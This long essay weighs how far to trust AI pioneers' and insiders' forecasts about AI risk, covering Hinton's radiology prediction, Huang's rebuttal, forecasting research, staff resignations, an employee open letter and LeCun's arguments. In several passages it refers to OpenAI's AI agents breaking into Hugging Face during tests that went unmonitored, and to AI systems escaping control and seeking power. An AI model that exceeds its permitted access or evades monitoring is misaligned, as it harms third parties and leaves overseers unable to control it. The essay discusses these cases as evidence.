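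Rising demand only partly explains why Hinton's prediction failed. If AI had cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent everywhere, as it did in the Swedish trial, the number of scans would have had to rise by 79 percent (1 ÷ 0.56 = 1.79) to keep the same radiologists equally busy. American caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population aged and more people had health insurance. AI has taken over less of the work than Hinton expected. Much of the Swedish saving came from using one reader instead of two, which would not help an American hospital that already used only one. In addition, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

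In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been wrong about the speed of change but right about its direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He may be right, but he no longer gives a date, which makes his prediction very hard to prove wrong.

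His newer forecasts about work have the same weakness. He told the senators that AI would cause massive unemployment, and that call centres would not escape as radiology had, because people do not want more calls when calls get cheaper. Fore (2026) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* that he repeated the forecast in August but said of the situation in ten years that "we have no idea what's going to happen". He misjudged radiology, the one profession he singled out, so his forecasts about the rest of the labour market deserve little deference.

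Hinton's technical forecasts are easier to check. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he told CNN that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that within a few years AI would do software jobs that take a person a month. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A working month is about twenty working days, so at his rate AI would reach month-long tasks in about two and a half years, which is so far consistent with his forecast.

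### Huang and the 10 percent

In September 2026 Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the leading AI chip maker, Nvidia, about Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing societal collapse. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He called such statements irresponsible and cited the advice about radiologists as one of Hinton's mistakes (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He also said that "all of his predictions have been wrong."

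Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

Huang objected that nobody has measured the 10 percent, and Hinton answered that a 10 percent risk would matter. These points can both be true, and whether all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is a separate question.

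Huang is right about measurement, and Hinton agrees with him. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", the same words he used in a 2025 interview that Fortune reported. At another event he said that such numbers "are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. His numbers also refer to different outcomes. In the 2025 interview, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI takes control, while at the other event he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Constantin reports Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. People could lose control of AI and survive, so extinction should normally get a lower number than takeover.

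Hinton sometimes claims to know more about the risk than his own uncertainty allows. In September he told the BBC that nobody knew how to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity properly. He also said that 10 percent seemed not unreasonable and that it would be foolish to say 1 percent, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). It is hard to see what rules out 1 percent if nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

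A guess can still be useful if the decision does not depend on its exact value. Suppose a passenger thinks a bus crash would be 1,000 times as bad as missing the trip. The passenger should stay off the bus if the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 1,000, so it makes no difference whether the chance is 1, 10 or 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to AI precautions with small downsides, such as outside testing. The exact risk matters more for precautions with large downsides. If a government thought that a long halt to AI development would prevent the catastrophe but do a twentieth as much damage, it should order the halt only if the risk is above 5 percent. The decision would then depend on whether the risk is Hinton's 10 percent or only 1 percent.

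The bus comparison also makes Hinton's guess seem better founded than he says it is elsewhere. A bus company can count its crashes, so a passenger who hears "10 percent" can assume that the figure is based on records, which Hinton's listeners cannot. People also lose little by waiting for a safer bus, whereas delaying AI would delay whatever medicines and other benefits it brings.

Huang told Klein that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". At the time, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Huang and Hinton disagree about how likely a loss of control is, but they disagree much less about what response it would justify.

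### Whether all of Hinton's predictions were wrong

Hinton's record includes a very large success, which is enough to refute "all". He worked on neural networks for forty years before AlexNet persuaded most of the field. In 1986 he proposed a way for a network to predict the next word in a sequence, the idea behind today's chatbots, according to CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, admits in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026) that he did not grasp the power of the approach and wonders whether Hinton did. It is surprising that Huang overlooks this success, since Hinton's students trained AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics chips and Nvidia's fortune comes largely from what followed.

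But the success should not count for too much. Many scientists spend their lives on unpopular ideas, and the public hears mainly about those whose ideas worked. Backing neural networks was also one long bet, not a series of forecasts with dates and probabilities. And the success doesn't help anyone choose between Hinton's views and LeCun's, because LeCun made the same bet and was also right.

Before 2022, the pioneers misjudged the pace of their own field. Hinton told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in 10 or fewer. ChatGPT surprised Bengio too. In 2016 Hinton expected change too soon, and a few years later both men expected it too late. Because their errors run in both directions, a listener cannot correct for them by adding or subtracting a few years.

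Hinton claims a more recent success. He told the Guardian that a few years ago people thought the idea of AI systems escaping control and communicating among themselves was far-fetched, "and it's all happened". The Hugging Face attack supports the general warning, although he did not say when it would happen or how likely it was.

### The sceptics' record

LeCun made his most famous failed prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, and that no text explains this because everybody knows it. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000". Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering the question correctly. His prediction was wrong, although one right answer does not show that a chatbot understands physics, and LeCun still says that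 chatbots do not.

In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason why language models could not be made reliable. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then the chance that an answer of n words is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Yann LeCun has argued that models that generate text word by word become less reliable as their answers get longer, because each word may introduce an error the model can't undo. If the error rate is 1 percent per word, the chance that a 500-word answer contains no errors is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 percent. The arithmetic is right, but models that reason step by step can notice a mistake and go back. At a debate in New York in March 2023, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using models that generate text word by word. His prediction has until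 2028 to come true, but most leading chatbots still work that way.

He was not alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

Huang's forecasts look much like Hinton's. In October 2017 he said that AI would make fully automated cars possible within four years. Four years later, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in part of the Phoenix area, but nobody could buy a car that could drive itself everywhere. As with Hinton's forecast about radiology, the technology worked in a narrow setting but the general prediction failed. In January 2025 Huang said that very useful quantum computers were probably about 20 years away. Two months later he invited the heads of quantum computing companies on stage to explain why he had been wrong. He also made predictions in the interview in which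 he said "enough predictions", including that the computing power used to evaluate AI could grow tenfold.

| Forecast | Who made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks will work | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun | right |
| AI will read scans better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Hinton, 2016 | about right for screening mammograms, wrong for hard cases |
| Hospitals should stop training radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | wrong |
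| Very capable AI is a distant prospect | Hinton and Bengio, before 2022 | too slow, as both now say |
| Text alone will never teach a model that objects move with a table | LeCun, 2022 | wrong |
| Nobody sensible will use word-by-word models by 2028 | LeCun, 2023 | open, but looks wrong |
| Fully automated cars within four years | Huang, 2017 | right only in a small area |
| Useful quantum computers in about 20 years | Huang, 2025 | not yet due, but he soon backed away |

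A percentage of correct predictions calculated from this table would be misleading, because the table contains famous remarks from people who have talked in public for decades, and their dull, accurate forecasts are less well recorded. The wider record is also discouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction, whenever it was made, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

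### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to expert judgment from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds and could not say how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

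1. The environment is regular, so that the signs an expert notices are reliably connected to what happens next.
2. The expert has had long practice with quick and clear feedback, and so has been able to learn those connections.

Chess players and experienced nurses meet both conditions, while people who pick shares mostly do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because confidence can grow when accuracy does not. Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that the same professional can have sound intuitions about one task and worthless ones about another. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) contrasts anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom learn which diseases they missed.

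Hinton's experience explains much of his record of predictions. He had long worked on neural networks but not with hospitals, insurers or patients, and his forecast about radiologists' jobs went wrong because he misjudged them.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well experts forecast in poor conditions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue. Experts who were in demand with the media tended to be less accurate, and people who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Events the experts had called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

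Tetlock later found people who forecast much better. In tournaments that began in 2011, he and his colleagues asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities on questions that would mostly be settled within a year or so. They scored each answer by the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. The best volunteers, the superforecasters, stayed good from year to year. They had the many questions and prompt results that Kahneman and Klein recommend. But in Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

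### Why nobody has a record on extinction

A forecast of human extinction by AI fails both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Forecasters have no regular environment to learn from, because no species has ever built something more intelligent than itself. They also get no feedback. A weather forecaster who says "10 percent" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but humanity can go extinct only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast.

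Humanity's survival would tell us very little about which expert had judged the risk of extinction better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction in the next 20 years at 10 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and a listener thinks each equally likely to be right. The first expert has given survival a probability of 90 percent and the second 99.9 percent, so if humanity survives the 20 years, the listener should favour the second expert by only 53 to 47. Superforecasters have answered questions about extinction in forecasting tournaments, but a good record on elections and wars does not show that they can predict extinction.

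This counts against the sceptics just as much. Huang has no better record on extinction than Hinton, and LeCun's statement that he is not worried "at all" is also an intuition formed without feedback. If anything, the experts in Tetlock's study who ruled events out are a reason to be wary of an estimate of zero, which, unlike an estimate of 1 or 10 percent, leaves no room for surprise.

The pioneers' predictions about what will happen before any catastrophe are more informative. Hinton told the Guardian that people have only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating. LeCun expects language models to give way to systems that learn how the physical world works. Both predictions can be checked within a few years, though Hinton would have to say more exactly what he expects to see.

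## Seniority, self-interest and inside information

Goldman's fourth test, which concerns an expert's interests, is hard to apply to "AI insiders" because people use the phrase for very different speakers. Hinton is a Nobel laureate in his late seventies with half a century of experience, and he has had no employer to fear since he stopped working for an AI company in 2023. Jacob Coxon was a little-known 27-year-old who helped to train Anthropic's models until he resigned in September 2026, so his knowledge was recent, and he gave up money to speak.

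### How far to trust eminence

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His reason was that experiments firing protons at lithium used far more energy than they released, because so few protons hit a nucleus. The next day Leo Szilard thought of a way round this problem. If a neutron split a nucleus and the nucleus released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei and keep the reaction going. In March 1939 Szilard showed that uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split.

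In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) used the story as a warning to his own field. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he drew a conclusion about every method anyone might think of. Long experience may even encourage that mistake, because an expert has seen so many ideas fail. A layperson in 1933 could not have avoided it by trusting eminent scientists, because they disagreed. Frederick Soddy, Rutherford's less famous former collaborator and also a Nobel laureate, had argued for years that people might one day release the energy in atoms.

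Russell chose the example of Rutherford because Rutherford turned out to be wrong. Experts who dismiss an idea are sometimes right, as most physicists were in 1989 when they quickly dismissed cold fusion, a supposed way to get nuclear energy at room temperature. LeCun's position also differs from Rutherford's, since LeCun expects machines to become very intelligent and thinks that people will be able to control them.

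The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) applied this rule, half in jest, to Russell's *Human Compatible* as a reason to listen to him about superintelligent AI. The rule supports the pioneers who warn that a catastrophe is possible, but it does not support Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

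Eminent scientists have also raised false alarms. William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in physics for the transistor, a basic component of modern computers. Late in life he warned that humanity faced genetic decline because less intelligent people were having more children, and he proposed paying people with low IQ scores to be sterilised. Geneticists rejected his theory, and average scores on intelligence tests had been rising for decades. Shockley is uncomfortably similar to Hinton, who also helped found a technology and late in life warned about the future of humanity. But Shockley knew little about genetics, whereas at least half of Hinton's argument concerns the machines he helped invent.

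Cases like Shockley's and Linus Pauling's show that a Nobel Prize does not protect people from bad ideas. But we can't tell from these cases whether laureates have more bad ideas than other people, because few people write about a laureate's sensible opinions.

### How eminent scientists shape a field

A famous scientist can also affect what other researchers are willing to say. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of the life sciences when a leading researcher died early. These deaths make a useful natural experiment because their timing usually has little to do with how the research was going.

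The sample contained 452 scientists. After a star died, their collaborators published far fewer articles in the star's area. In the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues, the number of articles by people who had not worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent on average. These additional articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the area, and outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

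The study covers biology and medicine, and a highly cited article is not necessarily correct. But if AI research works similarly, counting the researchers who share a pioneer's opinion will overstate the independent support for it, because some who disagree will keep quiet or work on something else. Until 2022 this effect would have worked against the warnings, since Hinton and Bengio both thought the danger was remote. It may now work in the warnings' favour. However, Hinton and Bengio are telling people that the approach that made them famous may be dangerous, which is hardly a defence of their own scientific territory.

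### Why a costly statement is more credible

American courts usually refuse to hear second-hand reports of what somebody said outside court. One exception is for a statement that could so harm the speaker's finances, property or legal position that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it. The speaker must also be unavailable to testify.

The likelihood ratio shows why this is sensible. Suppose a company's own scientist is under pressure to call its product safe. These illustrative figures give the chance that the scientist makes each statement.

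| What the scientist says | If the product is dangerous | If the product is safe | Likelihood ratio for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is dangerous" | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| "It is safe" | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |

A listener who starts at 50 percent should go up to 80 percent after the warning. The reassurance should bring that listener down only from 50 to 46 percent, because the scientist would probably have offered it anyway.

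A speaker's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong, since people also give up money and careers for false beliefs. In the earlier worked example, a pioneer had a 60 percent chance of warning if the risk was serious and a 20 percent chance if it was not. Suppose that 5 percentage points of each figure come from warnings made for personal gain. If the listener can rule those out, the chances fall to 55 and 15 percent, and the ratio between them rises from 3 to about 3.7. Most of the false alarms in this example are honest mistakes, which a sacrifice cannot rule out.

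### What Hinton and Bengio stood to gain or lose

Hinton's departure from Google was a smaller sacrifice than it looked. He was 75, he and two students had already sold Google their company for $44 million, and he praised Google's conduct when he left. He risked more by telling the public that the work he was famous for might end in disaster, which few scientists would say about their own work just to please an audience.

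One objection to Hinton's warnings is that he enjoys the attention. They made him far better known to the general public, and newspapers like stories about inventors who regret their inventions. But he already had the Turing Award, and his Nobel Prize was for research he had done decades earlier. A wish for attention might explain why he gives so many interviews, or why he sometimes speaks more confidently than his evidence allows, but it does little to explain why he changed his mind.

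Hinton may also own Google shares, which critics could cite as a conflict of interest. The shares would give him a reason to warn about AI if frightening talk attracts investors by making AI seem powerful, but a reason to keep quiet if it leads to regulation. He asks for regulation, which fits poorly with the theory that he warns to raise the share price, and one man's interviews are unlikely to move the price of a company of Google's size for long.

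In October 2026 Bengio admitted that "motivated reasoning" had led him to play down the danger for years, and wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to earlier warnings. A scientist gains little prestige by confessing this, so it is probably true. If he could ignore arguments he knew because he loved his work, there is reason to be wary of reassurance from others who love theirs. The admission is much weaker evidence that his present opinion is right, because someone who has misled himself once could do so again, this time by exaggerating the danger.

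Bengio now also has an organisation to support. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero that month and that it had "a plan to secure billions more". LawZero has no shareholders, and the money is for research, so he does not profit from it as an investor would. But its case for public funding depends on people believing that present AI is dangerous and that LawZero can build something safer. One proposed use of its system is independent oversight of more powerful AI agents (Fortune, 2026), so public fear of those agents strengthens LawZero's case.

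Bengio began to warn in 2023, before he founded LawZero in 2025 and received the government commitments in 2026, so the money cannot explain why he changed his mind. The funding is a better reason to discount his later claims about LawZero's prospects. In the essay that announced it, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that people were on a path to controllable AI. The essay was also partly a recruitment advertisement. He told his readers, many of them researchers at AI companies, that LawZero lacked time and "people like you".

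### What the sceptics stood to gain or lose

Huang suspects the motives of AI leaders who warn about AI risk. In September 2026 he told CBS there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He said that such claims made no sense coming from the people making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). He said he did not know the reasons, but suggested that the companies wanted relief from existing laws. Dina reports that he had never before heard chief executives ask to be freed from antitrust or product liability law so that they could pace themselves.

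The suspicion of self-interest has some basis. Competitors who agree to slow down together might break antitrust law, so they might need an exemption even if they sincerely wanted to make AI safer. A cartel that wanted to limit competition would ask for the same exemption. But that motive does not explain the warnings from Hinton or Bengio, who do not run companies that such an exemption would protect.

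Huang has a much larger commercial stake than either of them. A long slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales, so he has a reason to call the danger imaginary whether or not it is, and his denial is weak evidence. Some of his other remarks deserve more weight. He said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down, even though those laboratories are his customers. He also supports independent safety auditors and expects companies to devote far more computing power to evaluation, though the extra computing would sell more chips.

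Some of LeCun's views suit his interests and others do not. While he worked at Meta, he said publicly that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, although Meta was spending heavily on them. That opinion is more credible because it was awkward for him to hold. His view that AI will not wipe out humanity suited Meta, and it suits his company, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build the kind of AI he prefers. But he held that view before he had the company, just as Bengio began to warn about AI before he had LawZero. These ventures are a reason to be careful about what each man has said since, but they have no bearing on their original disagreement.

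### What Coxon and Robinson knew

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself.

Leaving Anthropic cost him shares in the company. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and would have received shares after six, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI and could profit if his warning made AI companies look more valuable, though he had attacked OpenAI as well. He also hoped to find work explaining the future of AI to the public, and a famous resignation helps with that.

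His testimony contains less evidence about the risk than the attention it received might suggest. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believed. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would do in future. In The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of his interview with Time, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, a conclusion that anyone who followed the news could have reached.

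Coxon could report first-hand what his colleagues thought. He said many of them agreed that the industry's course carried significant risks, but stayed because they had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was make their own work safe. He said people discussed the danger openly at Anthropic, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its staff leaked more. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that three Anthropic safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". This matters because outsiders often suspect that talk of extinction is marketing. Hubinger was describing a danger for which his employer had no plan while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that was unlikely to reassure investors.

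Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. A similar post in 2024 by Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, got 6.1 million, and one in February 2026 by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic got about 1 million. Lichtenberg points out that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon was junior to Leike and Hinton, and his larger audience does not make him a more reliable source.

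David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October, had worked there for three and a half years and said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major products. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method that "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought those failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

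Robinson's claim is narrower than Coxon's and easier to check. He was in a good position to judge how carefully OpenAI prepared its releases, and the attack on Hugging Face supports his claim, since OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Someone could accept everything Robinson wrote about the company's habits and still think extinction very unlikely, because careless management makes a danger worse but isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

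### A letter the companies endorsed

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,300 signatures by September. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

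akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 267 were anonymous, almost a quarter. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
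|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The low percentages do not mean that everyone else disagreed. The totals include all kinds of employees, and some may not have heard of the letter on its first day. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average suggests. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

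Signing also carried little risk for most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who sign a letter their employer supports are not speaking against their own interests. The anonymous signers presumably saw some risk, perhaps because they worked at companies whose leaders were less supportive of the letter.

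The letter's wording was also mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, objected to the opening line that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commute. thezvi replied that the letter was deliberately vague to let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. The number of signatures therefore measures support for the weakest reading of the letter, as it did for the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023.

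The letter is better evidence about how fast AI is advancing than about whether it could cause extinction. Its signatories, over a thousand employees of rival companies, know how much of their companies' research AI already does, which Hinton and Bengio can learn only from what the companies publish or what friends tell them. The signatories thought that AI might soon do most of this research, and that nobody was ready. But they had no comparable experience of systems more intelligent than themselves.

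### Executives who warn while building

Pachocki went further in an essay called "An Alien Mind". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His company had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, days before the report.

Such behaviour has several possible explanations. The executives may believe what they say but be unable to stop while rivals continue. They may be advertising, since a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that sceptics have long suspected this. Or they may want rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports a less flattering version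 of the first explanation from Coxon, who said that Anthropic was racing because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory, a belief any company could hold about itself.

Warning that AI is dangerous is a risky way to advertise it if governments take the warnings seriously. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the summer of 2026 US officials had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A chief executive who calls such products dangerous invites more restrictions of this kind.

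The companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their leaders' statements. At the end of September, for example, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Bengio wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough about it. He may be right about their conduct, but hypocrisy would not make their warnings false.

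### Who knows what, and who can say it

When Hinton began warning about AI, he had spent ten years at Google and had been able to see its work from the inside. By late 2026 that knowledge was more than three years old, and the models of 2023 were long out of date. He now offers general judgement about neural networks. People with more recent inside information are usually less free to share it.

| Who | What they can know at first hand | What may limit or colour what they say |
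|---|---|---|
| Founders of the field, such as Hinton and Bengio | how neural networks learn | little access to unreleased models; their reputations; LawZero's funding in Bengio's case |
| Former staff, such as Coxon and Robinson | their own team's work until the day they left | confidentiality agreements; any shares they still own |
| Current staff, such as Hubinger | unreleased models and internal tests | salary and shares; the risk of dismissal |
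| Executives, such as Amodei and Pachocki | what the company will build next | investors, regulators and rivals |

In 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies, as The Hill reported. Six signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. Both complaints could be fair, because the agreements may have prevented the employees from giving the details that readers need to judge how serious the accusations are.

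Staff also risk dismissal. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Companies have legitimate secrets, and nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. But colleagues who read about such a case may become more careful about what they say, so silence from current staff is poor evidence that they are unworried.

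### Whether worried staff should leave

Five days after Robinson's resignation became public, Bengio published his appeal for safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to. He rejected the argument that each company or country must build such AI first because the others would be worse, since in his view none of them was ready to do so safely.

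He also conceded the other side's main point, that people inside have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public. Those who stay can test unreleased models, argue against a launch and notice when something goes wrong. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and the 30 most worried resign. It may still train its next model on schedule, with the 70 least worried checking it. The 30 who left would know less about each new model and could give the public first-hand warnings only about the older ones.

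When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses a researcher who was making its models more powerful, but when a safety researcher leaves, it loses a check on those models. Bengio's argument is therefore strongest for the people who build the models, although his headline is addressed to those who "prioritize safety", many of whom do other work. The argument might be stronger for safety researchers if enough of them left at once, because experienced ones are hard to replace and a company without them would struggle to call itself responsible.

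Hubinger shows that someone can stay at Anthropic and still speak publicly about the problem they work on. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) found his estimate newsworthy because he was paid to work on the problem and was willing to state the estimate publicly in his own name. But he could do so only because Anthropic tolerated it, and someone who stays to keep their influence has a reason to avoid saying anything that would make them lose that influence.

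Researchers can sometimes get inside information without working for an AI company. METR and Redwood Research read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack as outsiders and published conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI. But they relied on OpenAI to give them the transcripts, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

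## Disagreement among the pioneers and counts of expert opinion

Goldman's fifth test is whether other experts agree. Hinton and Bengio warn about AI risk, but LeCun, the third deep-learning pioneer, has argued against the warnings for years. He knows neural networks as well as they do, so his reasons need the same scrutiny as theirs.

### LeCun's case

LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that today's language models are a dead end, and that engineers can build powerful machines that are safe.

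LeCun set out the first claim in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one. AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They also argued that intelligent animals don't always seek dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species sometimes fight over females, which LeCun and Zador took as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They expected AI to bring new weapons and disrupt the economy, and they thought fear of a robot takeover distracted people from these dangers.

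This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine would crave power for its own sake, but a weaker one to Hinton and Russell, who think a machine would seek control as a means to some other goal. People have driven orangutans close to extinction without any particular wish to dominate them, largely by clearing forests for timber and palm oil.

LeCun repeated the second claim in Seoul in October 2026. He said that current AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that AI improves gradually, in many fields at once, so a system able to rule humanity could not appear suddenly. But software development is a large exception, because AI companies need that skill to automate their own research, and OpenAI's agents used it to break into Hugging Face. Some of LeCun's former colleagues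 also disagree about the pace. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta, signed the employees' letter of July 2026 with a comment, reproduced by akrolsmir, that the leading laboratories will soon have AI able to outdo the most talented humans in nearly every kind of intelligence.

For the third claim, LeCun relies on his "objective-driven" design, which has hardwired goals and guardrails. He told an audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Unlike a chatbot, the machine he proposes would plan its actions to achieve an explicit objective, which removes one reason for doubting Russell. LeCun thinks such a machine is easier to control because engineers can change its objective directly.

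### The argument with Russell and Bengio in 2019

When LeCun posted the Scientific American article on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others challenged him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

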